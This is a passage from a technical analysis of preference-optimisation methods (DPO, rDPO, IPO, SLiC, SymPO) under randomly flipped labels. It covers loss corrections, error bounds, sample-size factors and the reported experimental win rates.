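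The likelihood's gradient weight contains the factor 1 − 2ε, which is zero at ε = 0.5 and negative above it. Xu and colleagues use the same behaviour in their loss for pair-dependent flips, where a pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 contributes nothing to the gradient and a higher estimate reverses the label. They argue that this is more stable than the uniform corrections of cDPO and rDPO, though it needs a flip-rate estimate for every pair.

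### A loss with no lower bound

The DPO loss is never negative, but at ε = 0.1 the corrected loss on a single pair is negative for every margin above about 1.55. At large margins it falls by 0.125 for each further unit of margin, so it has no lower bound.

This can do harm when a pair has few labels. With many labels, votes for the other answer counteract it. If a share q of the recorded votes favours a, the corrected loss is lowest where σ(z) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which has a finite solution only if q lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. On the example pair, the best margin is infinite when q is 0.9 or more, which happens about 2% of the time with 100 labels and 44% of the time with ten. Under plain DPO, the best margin with ten labels is infinite only if all ten favour a, which happens 14% of the time.

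Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1. Margins then stay finite only because pairs share parameters, and raising the margin on one pair lowers it on others. For a log-linear policy, the condition is that, for every direction of change in θ, the pairs whose recorded winner loses margin account for more than a share ε of the total absolute change in margins. A neural network large enough to fit every pair separately does not meet this condition, because it can raise the margin of every recorded winner at once, including winners created by flipped labels.

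Plain DPO's loss also keeps falling as margins grow on such a network, but its gradient weight shrinks towards zero. If a margin starts at zero and each training step moves it by exactly its gradient weight, it reaches about 7 after 1,000 steps under plain DPO and about 127 under rDPO. Under cDPO it never exceeds 2.20.

None of this contradicts the unbiasedness proof, which concerns a policy chosen without looking at the labels. Training chooses the policy by looking at them. Take a large dataset with one label per pair and ε = 0.1, and compare two policies:

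| Policy | Corrected loss on the noisy labels | DPO loss on the clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 5 for every true winner | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Margin of 5 for every recorded winner | −0.62 | 0.51 |

The corrected loss is accurate for the first policy, which does not depend on the flips. It is far too low for the second, which has memorised the flips and so never incurs the large losses that should offset the negative ones. Minimising the corrected loss therefore leads to the second policy.

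Image classification offers evidence that this happens in practice. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* trained classifiers with an unbiased loss on labels that each name a class the image does *not* belong to.

In that 2018 paper, the average training loss of a linear model on handwritten digits fell below zero after around 100 passes through the data. The loss of a network with one hidden layer became negative much sooner, and its test accuracy then dropped sharply. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) reports that overfitting often begins almost exactly when the training loss turns negative. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) describes the same failure in several other kinds of training with imperfect labels.

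For flipped labels, *SIGUA* (2018) warns that backward correction leads flexible networks to negative losses and overfitting. The results of Patrini and colleagues are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, they changed 20% of the labels at random and gave both corrections the true flip matrix. In one run each, accuracy was 57.9% without correction, 55.1% with the backward version and 64.0% with the forward version. Under heavier noise that moved labels between similar classes, the backward version reached 36.8%, compared with 17.1% without correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that the backward version suffers from numerical error in the matrix inversion or from a harder optimisation problem. Numerical error cannot explain trouble with rDPO, whose two-by-two matrix has an exact inverse, but rDPO's loss still has no lower bound.

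One remedy is to limit the margins. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory limits them by assuming bounded parameters and bounded policy scores. Short training has a similar effect. Their sentiment experiment drew 16,000 pairs in total from a training set of 10,000, so the policy had little opportunity to memorise individual labels, which may partly explain why rDPO did well there.

Another remedy, from *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, is to take the absolute value of any averaged loss term that could turn negative. This makes the estimate biased, but the bias vanishes as the data grow and the error bound shrinks at the same rate as before. In rDPO the absolute value would have to be applied to an average over many pairs, because negative losses on single pairs cancel the large losses on flipped ones. Overfitting can also begin well before the average loss reaches zero. If every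 pair had a true win probability of 0.9, a policy could not bring the average clean loss below 0.325 without memorising labels, so a corrected training loss of 0.1 would already be a sign of overfitting.

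## Bounding the error of corrected DPO and computing a sample size

A loss that is right on average can still have a bad minimiser, as with the policy that memorised every flip. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out for rDPO under stated assumptions. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the distance between the learned parameters and the optimal policy's. Theorem 4.4 converts this into a bound on the sub-optimality gap, which can be used to compute how many preference pairs are enough for a given flip rate.

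### What the theorems assume

Theorem 4.2 needs all of the following:

- Clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and random flips then reverse them at a rate ε below one half that the learner knows.
- Prompts are independent of each other, and both answers to a prompt are independent draws from the reference policy.
- The policy class is realisable, meaning that it contains the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective (with parameters θ*) as well as the reference policy. For log-linear policies, true reward differences must then be linear in the features.
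- Parameters are bounded. No parameter vector is longer than B, and its entries sum to zero, which removes a direction that preferences cannot determine. The score f_θ(x, a) stays between −α₀ and α₀, and the constants α₁ and α₂ limit its first and second derivatives in θ. A log-linear policy with features no longer than L has α₀ = LB, α₁ = L and α₂ = 0.
- Training finds the exact minimiser of the average corrected loss within this class.

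Theorem 4.4 is narrower because it covers only log-linear policies, assumes the true reward lies between 0 and r_max, and requires the features of the reference policy's answers to vary in every direction.

Let x_i be the features of the first answer in pair i minus those of the second, and let Σ̂ be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the n pairs. The notation ‖v‖_A stands for √(vᵀAv). For log-linear policies with d parameters, Theorem 4.2 gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

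‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ̂+λI) ≤ C / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] · √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] + C′B√λ.

C and C′ are constants without stated values, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(4βα₀) + e^(−4βα₀)). The number λ can take any positive value and appears only in the analysis. It is not a training setting, since the rDPO loss has no penalty term.

When λ is negligible, β times the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the policy's margins on the pairs in the data. That error shrinks like 1/√n, and label flips enlarge its bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε).

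Theorem 4.4 then bounds the gap in true reward:

r*(π*) − r*(π̂) ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ̂+λI), provided that λ ≥ C√[d log(4d/δ)/n].

The condition number κ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of the features' variance under a policy to their variance in the same direction under the reference policy, taken over all directions and all policies in the class.

### From a zero gradient to a margin error

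The proof begins at θ*, where the gradient of the corrected loss averages to zero, just as the pushes on the example pair balanced at its true margin. Ignoring the constant factor 1/(1 − 2ε), each recorded label (1 or 0) pushes the margin by the label minus p̃, the predicted probability that the label is 1. This difference averages to zero only if p̃ is the true probability, so this step relies on the choice model, realisability and the known flip rate.

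The curvature determines how far a small error in the gradient can move the minimum. As a function of the margin, the same loss has second derivative (1 − 2ε)σ′(z), where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so flips flatten it. At a margin of 2.20 the curvature is 0.090 without flips, 0.072 at ε = 0.1 and 0.018 at ε = 0.4. The recorded label does not appear in this formula because the logistic loss, unlike the probit loss, has the same curvature at z and −z. The constant γ is the smallest value of σ′(z) at any margin the class allows, so the curvature in a direction v is at least γβ²(1 − 2ε)‖v‖²_Σ̂.

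With finitely many pairs, the gradient at θ* is only close to zero. It is an average of n independent, bounded terms with mean zero, so a concentration inequality bounds its size. With probability 1 − δ, the gradient is at most of order β√[(d + log(1/δ))/n] in a norm matched to Σ̂ + λI. The bound depends on d because each of the d directions adds about 1/n to the squared norm.

Because θ̂ minimises the loss, moving from θ* to θ̂ cannot raise it. The slope can lower the loss by at most the size of the gradient times the distance moved, while the curvature raises it in proportion to the square of that distance. The distance is therefore at most of the order of the gradient divided by the curvature, which is the first term of the bound. In directions where Σ̂ shows no variation, there is no curvature to bound the distance, so the proof uses the limit B instead, which gives the term C′B√λ.

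### From margins to rewards

The difference in expected reward between two policies is at most r_max times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. For log-linear policies on a given prompt, the KL divergence is half of a squared distance between the parameters,

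KL(π* ‖ π̂) = ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_π (θ̂ − θ*),

where Σ_π is the covariance of the features under some policy π whose parameters lie between θ* and θ̂.

The data don't measure Σ_π directly, because all the answers came from the reference policy. The factor κ accounts for the difference between Σ_π and the reference policy's covariance. The condition on λ ensures that Σ̂ + λI, which is computed from a sample, is at least as large as the true covariance of the feature differences. Combining these inequalities gives Theorem 4.4.

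Practitioners often monitor the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers. A similar argument bounds the policy's shortfall on this measure, which also shrinks like √(d/n) if Σ̂ is invertible.

### When the error falls like 1/√n

The abstract of the rDPO paper gives the gap as order (1/(1 − 2ε))·√(d/n) for log-linear policies with good coverage. But Theorem 4.4 requires λ to be at least of order √(d/n), and substituting this into C′B√λ gives

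√κ/[γβ(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n) + √κ · d^(1/4)/n^(1/4).

For large n the second term dominates. Halving it takes 16 times as many pairs, while halving the first term takes only four times as many. The second term does not depend on ε, so it would be present even with perfect labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues say that the slow term disappears if Σ̂ is invertible, but the proof requires Σ̂ to be at least a fixed fraction of its population value. Invertibility doesn't ensure this, because a direction might appear in only one pair and leave Σ̂ barely invertible. If no x_i is longer than 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance is ξ, a standard matrix inequality guarantees the stronger condition with probability 1 − δ once n ≥ 8 log(d/δ)/ξ. In the earlier prompt with answers a, b and c, c has probability 0.001. With one feature that is 1 for c and 0 otherwise, ξ is about 0.002, so at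 δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires about 12,000 pairs, about 24 of which would contain c.

In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues remove the slow term without this condition and without changing the estimator. They use the reduction to logistic regression with adjusted labels (ỹ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ỹ is 1 for a recorded win and 0 for a recorded loss. At ε = 0.1 the adjusted labels are 1.125 and −0.125. Averaged over the flips, the adjusted label equals the true label. The same adjustment recovers a proportion from randomised-response answers, so their bound for private labels also applies to random flips, with the privacy factor (e^ε_priv + 1)/(e^ε_priv − 1) equal to 1/(1 − 2ε).

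The better rate comes from a sharper comparison between Σ̂ and its population value Σ. Chowdhury and colleagues use an inequality that allows an absolute error of about √(d/n) in every direction, so λ has to be that large to compensate. Zhou and colleagues use a lemma that bounds the relative error. Once λ is of order d/n, up to a logarithm, Σ̂ + λI lies between one third and five thirds of Σ + λI in every direction. The term with √λ then also shrinks like √(d/n).

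The relative version is sharper because a rare feature also has a small sampling error. In the example, about 20 of 10,000 pairs contain c, give or take four or five, so the observed share is about 0.0020 with a standard error of 0.00045. An absolute error of 1/√n would be 0.01, five times the share.

For neural policies, no choice of λ gives a vanishing error. The second term of Theorem 4.2 is then

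C′B · √[λ + α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B],

and the parts with α₂ stay the same however large n is. They come from the curvature of the network's own scores, which can bend the loss downwards. The proof has to subtract the worst case, and more data do not improve it. Take β = 0.1, a largest margin of 1 and α₂ = 0.01. The middle part alone contributes about 0.8 · C′B at ε = 0.1 and 1.6 · C′B at ε = 0.4. If no x_i is longer than 1, the limit on the parameters already guarantees a distance of at most 2B with no data at all, so unless C′ is small the bound says very little.

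This weakness in the proof means that the proved rate covers a language model only when training changes just the last layer. It is not evidence that rDPO fails on neural networks. Chowdhury and colleagues write that a sub-optimality bound for neural policies follows by "appropriate adaptation" of the log-linear argument, but they do not carry out the adaptation, and the parameter error they would start from does not vanish.

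### What flips cost in data

To guarantee a gap of at most Δ when Σ̂ is invertible, Chowdhury and colleagues give the sample size

n ≥ κd / [Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²].

The flip rate ε affects the sample size given by the formula only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor multiplies the number of pairs required with clean data by 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

A cleverer loss could not avoid this growth. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove a lower bound for every estimator that uses locally private labels. For large enough n, the expected squared parameter error, in the same norm as above, is at least of order

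d/n + d/[(e^ε_priv − 1)² n].

Any estimator computed from randomly flipped labels is private in this sense, so the bound applies to it. Substituting e^ε_priv = (1 − ε)/ε turns the bound into (d/n)·[1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²]. The corresponding upper bound grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Ignoring the unspecified constants and γ, the two noise factors never differ by more than a factor of five, and both grow without limit at the same rate as ε approaches one half.

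The proof of the lower bound depends on how well labels can distinguish two candidate reward functions. Suppose one predicts a win rate of 0.50 on some pair and the other predicts 0.60. After labels are flipped at rate ε = 0.4, the predicted rates are 0.50 and 0.52. The difference is five times smaller, so telling the two functions apart takes about 25 times as many labels.

The lower bound applies to the error in the parameters, not to the sub-optimality gap. A policy with inaccurate parameters can still give good answers, for example when one answer is so much better that the policy would choose it under any reasonable margin.

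The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² can also understate how many more labels are needed when labels are noisy, because it compares two upper bounds and the one for clean data is looser. For a single pair with many labels, the large-sample variance of the fitted margin is p̃(1 − p̃)/[(1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)²n]. Dividing this by its value at ε = 0 gives the exact factor by which noise increases the number of labels needed for the same precision.

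| Flip rate ε | Factor in the bound | Exact, p = 0.6 | Exact, p = 0.9 | Exact, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 16 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 26 | 68 | 607 |

The bound's factor is accurate for close pairs but far too low for clear ones, because their clean labels hardly vary and flips add most of the variance. At p = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, nine out of ten recorded votes for the worse answer are flips. The noise-aware likelihood has the same variance, since on a single pair it fits the same margin as rDPO. Few applications need the margin of a 0.99 pair to high precision, though, so the last column matters less for the quality of answers than for the accuracy of the margins.

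The 2023 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues proves an error bound for the noise-aware likelihood only at low flip rates. It assumes a linear reward model and requires ε_priv > 2LB, where 2LB is the largest reward difference that the limits on features and parameters allow. Equivalently, the flip rate ε must be smaller than the probability of the least likely choice the model permits. If the largest difference is 2.20, which corresponds to p = 0.9, then ε must be below 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the bound contains a noise factor of about 155, compared with 1.11 for the corrected loss. The proof needs this condition because it relies on a strongly convex loss, and the likelihood is no longer strongly convex when flips are more common than genuine choices of the lower-reward response. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore designed a loss for randomised response that stays convex at every flip rate, and the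 rDPO loss applies the same idea to DPO.

### The range of margins can cost more than the flips

The sample-size formula also contains 1/γ², which depends on 4βα₀, the largest margin the policy class allows. The curvature of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, and the proof has to allow for every pair lying where the curvature is smallest.

| Largest margin 4βα₀ | Highest preference probability | 1/γ² |
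|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 490 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3,200 |

Raising the largest margin from 1 to 4 multiplies the required data by about 124, and raising the flip rate from 0 (clean labels) to 0.4 multiplies it by 25.

Realisability prevents a smaller β from reducing 4βα₀. The optimal policy's margins equal the true reward differences whatever β is, so the class must allow margins at least as large as the largest reward difference, and a smaller β requires a larger α₀. Chowdhury and colleagues hold α₀ fixed when they describe the error as growing like e^β/β, and conclude that β needs tuning. Zhou and colleagues write 1/γ as growing exponentially with the largest reward, which shows that the difficulty comes from the preferences themselves.

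The separate factor 1/β² arises because the policy's log-probabilities are margins divided by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in a margin becomes an error of 1 in the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The bound can be pessimistic here too, since a small β made the gap almost disappear in the earlier two-answer example.

Zhou and colleagues report that a factor like 1/γ appears in nearly all existing guarantees for learning from Bradley-Terry preferences. They attribute one exception, a 2024 result by Mandal and colleagues on RLHF with corrupted data, to a reversed inequality in its proof. The lower bound above does not contain γ, so it does not show how much of the dependence on γ is unavoidable.

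The single-pair calculation suggests that the answer depends on the noise. With clean labels, the variance of the fitted margin is 1/[p(1 − p)n], which grows like 1/γ on the most extreme pair rather than 1/γ², because the labels on such a pair are so predictable that their low variance cancels one factor of 1/γ. Flipped labels are less predictable. At ε = 0.4, p̃(1 − p̃) is close to one quarter on every pair, so the variance grows like 1/γ². The combined effect of flipped labels and a wide range of margins is therefore worse than their separate effects would suggest.

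### Why every policy needs coverage

Correcting the labels leaves κ unchanged. In the example with the rare answer c, the feature for c has variance 0.001 under the reference policy. Its variance is highest, at 0.25, under a policy that answers c half of the time, so κ is about 250. That is ten times the factor by which flipping 40% of the labels increases the required sample size.

The maximum over all policies comes from the KL divergence. The covariance in that formula is computed under some policy between the optimal one and the learned one, and before the data arrive, the learned one could be almost any policy in the class. Even if the optimal policy never answered c, the DPO loss would not prevent the learned policy from doing so.

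RLHF can avoid this by being pessimistic, as in the version that Zhou and colleagues analyse alongside DPO. That version builds the set of all reward functions compatible with the data, then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward over that set, measured relative to a fixed reference. A policy that relies on rarely seen answers scores badly because some compatible reward function gives those answers a low reward. The bound then depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. If the comparison policy never answers c and the fixed reference is the reference policy, the corresponding condition number is about 0.5 instead of 250.

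Standard DPO has no such safeguard. Song and colleagues prove that, even with clean labels, DPO needs coverage of every policy to guarantee convergence to the optimal one, so a better proof could not remove this requirement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from a related analysis that data selection should ensure that high-reward answers are present, as well as favour pairs with a clear preference. Changing the objective, as the χPO family of methods does, can reduce the requirement to single-policy coverage.

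### Using the sample-size formula

Even in favourable conditions, κ grows with the number of features, d. If no feature vector is longer than L, the smallest eigenvalue of the reference policy's covariance is at most L²/d. Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume an eigenvalue of this order. Under that assumption, κ is of order d and the required n is of order d².

For 100 features, κ = 100, β = 0.1, a largest margin of 1 and a target gap of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 2.6 billion pairs with clean labels and 4 billion with ε = 0.1. Neither figure includes the unknown constant. Both describe the worst problem that satisfies the assumptions, so they are unsuitable for planning a dataset.

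The ratios are more useful. Suppose plain DPO reaches the desired quality with 5,000 clean pairs, and the only other labels available have a known flip rate of 0.2. The factor of 2.8 suggests collecting about 14,000 noisy pairs. If most pairs have a clear winner, with p around 0.9, estimating the margins as accurately would take nearly 30,000.

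## Applying the correction to other pairwise losses

The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased uses no property of l, so the same formula applies to any pairwise loss. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to the squared loss, the hinge loss and reward-model training, but they only define the corrected loss for the first two. Working out the explicit forms shows that the correction only changes β for the squared loss but makes the hinge loss non-convex.

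### Squared loss: a change of β

IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains with l(z) = (z − ½)², which pulls the recorded winner's margin towards ½ instead of raising it for ever. Substituting this into the correction formula gives

l̂(z) = z² − z/(1 − 2ε) + ¼ = (z − 1/[2(1 − 2ε)])² + constant.

This is the same parabola with its target moved from ½ to 1/[2(1 − 2ε)], which is 0.625 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 0.4. Since z is β times a difference in implicit rewards, multiplying β by 1 − 2ε has the same effect as the correction. Corrected IPO with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.4 is therefore plain IPO with β = 0.02, apart from a constant factor on the loss that can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

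Flipped labels shrink every pair's IPO margin in the same proportion, so one value of β can correct for them. Given many labels on a pair, IPO fits the margin p − ½ if the labels are clean and p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) if some are flipped. At p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the margin drops from 0.4 to 0.32, and the correction restores it to 0.4. Liang and colleagues derive the same shrinkage for a pair whose first answer always wins, and conclude that IPO does not tolerate noise. DPO's margins shrink in proportions that vary between pairs, so no single value of β corrects them all.

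Anyone who tunes β for IPO on clean validation data is therefore already searching over corrected versions of the loss, without needing to know ε. Keeping β fixed as the noise grows puts IPO at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues chose β on data without added flips and kept it when they flipped 40% of the labels. For summarisation they used 0.5, whereas the correction would have given 0.1. IPO's win rate on that task with Mistral-7B fell from 62.0% to 45.2%, and a smaller β might have recovered some of that loss in performance.

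For a log-linear policy with unconstrained parameters, the correction multiplies θ − θ_ref by 1/(1 − 2ε). The ranking of answers by implicit reward stays the same, and only the distance from the reference policy changes.

The corrected quadratic loss also has a minimum. When ε = 0.1, a network that memorises every recorded label, including the flipped ones, stops at a margin of 0.625, whereas under rDPO the margins would keep growing.

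The corrected loss stays convex here because of a general result that *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) states, following Natarajan and colleagues. If a convex loss l has the same second derivative at z and −z, the corrected loss has second derivative [(1 − ε) − ε] · l″(z)/(1 − 2ε) = l″(z). The squared and logistic losses both meet this condition.

### Hinge loss: a kink and no floor

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) together with a regularisation term, which Chowdhury and colleagues leave out. The plain hinge loss ignores a pair once its margin passes 1. After correction it has three straight pieces:

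| Margin z | Corrected hinge loss | Slope at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | (1 − ε)(1 − z)/(1 − 2ε) | −1.125 |
| −1 to 1 | 1 − z/(1 − 2ε) | −1.25 |
| Above 1 | −ε(1 + z)/(1 − 2ε) | −0.125 |

The corrected loss is not convex. Its slope drops from −1.125 to −1.25 at z = −1, creating a concave kink, so training can have local minima even for a log-linear policy. Above z = 1, the loss keeps falling without a lower bound. As with rDPO, if more than a fraction 1 − ε of the recorded votes on a pair agree, that pair has no finite best margin.

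The hinge loss also gains less from the correction than DPO does. On a single pair with many labels, the plain hinge loss fits a margin of 1 for any win probability between ½ and 1. Random flips don't change which response wins the majority of labels, so the fitted margin stays the same. The correction matters only when pairs share parameters and the policy has to trade one pair off against another.

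The corrected loss has no lower bound whenever the original loss l(z) approaches zero for confident right answers but grows without limit for confident wrong ones. The hinge and logistic losses both behave this way, so the subtracted term ε·l(−z) dominates at large margins. For the exponential loss e^(−z), the corrected version falls exponentially. The squared loss keeps a lower bound after correction because it also penalises margins that are too large.

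### The error bound stays behind

These corrected losses are all unbiased under random label flips at a known rate. But the proof of rDPO's parameter bound also relies on a zero average gradient at the optimal policy and a minimum curvature. The squared and hinge losses each lack at least one of these properties.

The IPO loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so the troublesome constant γ would disappear. But its average gradient is zero where the margin is p − ½. For a pair with p = 0.9, that margin is 0.4, while the true reward difference under Bradley-Terry is 2.20. For log-linear policies, a least-squares argument could bound the distance to IPO's own target, but not the gap to the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The hinge loss has no curvature between its kinks, and its fitted margin of 1 does not depend on the size of the reward difference.

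Neither IPO nor SLiC assumes a choice model such as Bradley-Terry, which Chowdhury and colleagues see as a potential advantage. But their proof depends on the link between margins and rewards that such a model provides. They claim that the corrected versions of both losses are unbiased but state no bound, and their experiments include IPO and SLiC only in uncorrected form. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds with a squared loss, but they apply it to predicted probabilities instead of margins.

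### Reward models and rPPO

The logistic correction applies to RLHF almost unchanged, with the difference between the reward model's two rewards replacing the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues train the reward model with the corrected loss, then train the language model on its rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They call this procedure robust PPO (rPPO). PPO itself needs no modification because only the reward model is trained on labels. Their comparison is cPPO, a variant with label smoothing in the reward model.

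Under the corrected loss, a large reward model can memorise flips and inflate its reward differences, just as a policy can inflate its margins. The best policy for a given reward model depends on r̂/β, so doubling every reward difference has the same effect as halving β. Inflated reward differences therefore do damage by weakening the KL penalty. Without the correction, flips shrink the fitted reward differences, which strengthens the penalty. A developer who switches from plain to corrected reward training should expect to retune β.

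Chowdhury and colleagues' earlier paper on private labels bounds the parameter error for a linear reward model. They argue for rPPO as a whole only from unbiasedness, which does not cover what PPO does with answers the reward model scores inaccurately.

### Symmetric losses need no flip rate

For a symmetric loss, where l(z) + l(−z) = K, the uncorrected loss at the true winner's margin z averages over random flips to

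(1 − ε) l(z) + ε l(−z) = (1 − ε) l(z) + ε[K − l(z)] = (1 − 2ε) l(z) + εK.

The noisy average is the clean loss times a positive constant, plus another constant, so both have the same minimiser and we don't need to know ε to find it. Applying the correction would give [l(z) − εK]/(1 − 2ε), which again only rescales and shifts the loss. The minimiser is the same for every policy class, including one that cannot represent the true preferences.

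Nishimori and colleagues build a training method on this property, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). It replaces the logistic function in DPO with a symmetric loss of the same margin. They consider three:

| Loss | l(z) | K | Gradient weight at z = −4 | At z = 0 | At z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | 1 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
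| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Their sample code for the ramp uses ½ − z instead, which is also symmetric but goes flat at margins of ±½ rather than ±1.

The sigmoid and ramp losses are robust but non-convex. Like the noise-aware likelihood, they produce very small gradients on pairs that the policy confidently ranks the wrong way, and the ramp loss produces no gradient when the margin is below −1. The starting point is favourable because the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so every margin is zero, where both losses are steep.

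A convex loss would avoid the problem, but the only convex losses that satisfy l(z) + l(−z) = K are straight lines. Differentiating the condition twice gives l″(z) + l″(−z) = 0. A convex loss has no negative second derivative, so both terms must be zero. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) likewise concludes that the linear loss is essentially the only convex loss immune to random flips.

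This fits with Long and Servedio's 2010 proof that random label flips can reduce a linear classifier to guessing when its loss is convex, non-negative and approaches zero at large margins, as the logistic loss does. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) avoids this problem with the unhinged loss, which is convex but has no lower bound. rDPO avoids it in the same way, since its loss also has no lower bound. Multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the rDPO loss is (1 − 2ε) l(z) − εz, which approaches −z/2 as ε approaches one half, so at high flip rates rDPO is nearly equivalent to training with the unhinged loss.

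Plain DPO is also close to training with the unhinged loss when all margins are small, because −log σ(z) ≈ 0.69 − z/2 for a margin z near zero. While the margins stay small, label flips mostly just slow training. Van Rooyen and colleagues similarly show that strong regularisation makes most standard classifiers robust to random label flips.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows experimentally that the missing lower bound causes problems of its own for the unhinged loss. As a compromise, it proposes a convex "barrier hinge" loss that is symmetric over only part of its range.

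### From the right order to a better policy

Symmetric losses do not recover how strong a preference is. The sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin for a pair with p = 0.6, just as it is for a pair with p = 0.99. The fitted policy therefore cannot match the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. Nishimori and colleagues instead prove the weaker result that the learned policy has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy.

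Besides class-conditional flip rates below one half, which they reduce to random flips by a lemma that fails when errors follow the answer, they assume that:

- the better answer in every pair has a true win probability above one half;
- every possible pair of answers occurs in the data with positive probability;
- at least two answers differ in true reward, and the reference policy gives every answer some probability.

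The proof uses the fact that a symmetric loss has the same minimiser on noisy and clean labels. If the loss is also "classification-calibrated", its minimiser predicts the more probable winner on every pair. By the first assumption, the learned reward then ranks all answers in the same order as the true reward, a property Nishimori and colleagues call rank preservation.

The last step turns the ranking into a gain in reward. Let w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a) be the factor by which training changed the probability of answer a. Then

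E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] = Cov(r, w),

where the covariance is taken over answers from the reference policy. If w rises with the true reward, the covariance is positive. Suppose three equally likely answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and training multiplies their probabilities by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The expected reward rises from 1 to 1.33. With factors of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 the order is just as good but the gain is less than 0.01, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of unspecified size.

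The argument fails for the unhinged loss. The theorem requires a single reward function that reaches the lowest possible loss on every pair at once. Under the sigmoid and ramp losses, a reward function can do this, at least in the limit, by putting the rewards in the right order with large enough gaps between them. The unhinged loss has no lowest value. If the true order is a, b, c, a reward function can put b and c in the wrong order and still drive the average loss to minus infinity by raising the reward of a alone. Nishimori and colleagues include the unhinged loss among those their theorem covers, but this counterexample satisfies the theorem's conditions and contradicts its conclusion.

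Even for the other two losses, the guarantee barely distinguishes SymPO from DPO. On the earlier example pair with ε = 0.1, plain DPO fits a margin of 1.52, which is too small but still positive, so it also improves on the reference policy. Symmetric losses mainly help when the policy class is restricted, because flips can then change which policy DPO selects. The rank-preservation proof does not cover this case, since it requires a class flexible enough to rank every pair correctly.

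Nor do Nishimori and colleagues prove any finite-sample rate. They say themselves that their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns the minimiser of the average loss over unlimited data. For a bounded loss, a crude rate follows from standard tools. To choose among N fixed policies and come within Δ of the lowest clean sigmoid loss with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 log(2N/δ)/[(1 − 2ε)²Δ²].

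With N = 1,000 and Δ = δ = 0.05, this requires about 8,500 pairs with clean labels and 212,000 at ε = 0.4. The increase is the same factor of 25 as for rDPO, so not needing to know the flip rate does not reduce the extra data needed to offset the flips. The calculation bounds only the sigmoid loss, which falls short of a bound on the reward.

### How SymPO performs

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits. The digit served as the true reward, labels followed Bradley-Terry, and random flips came on top. After 100 passes through 10,000 pairs, the models identified the larger digit with the following accuracy, averaged over five runs:

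| Loss | No flips | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses clearly help here, though they still drop by over 20 points at ε = 0.4. The shared minimiser does not prevent this drop because, by the factor (1 − 2ε)², 10,000 labels at that flip rate are equivalent to only about 400 clean ones. The unhinged loss does badly even without flips. The comparison does not include a corrected logistic loss, so it does not show whether a symmetric loss beats a correction with the right ε.

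The language-model experiment does include rDPO, with the true flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with reference answers. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, ε = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, ε = 0.4 |
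|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

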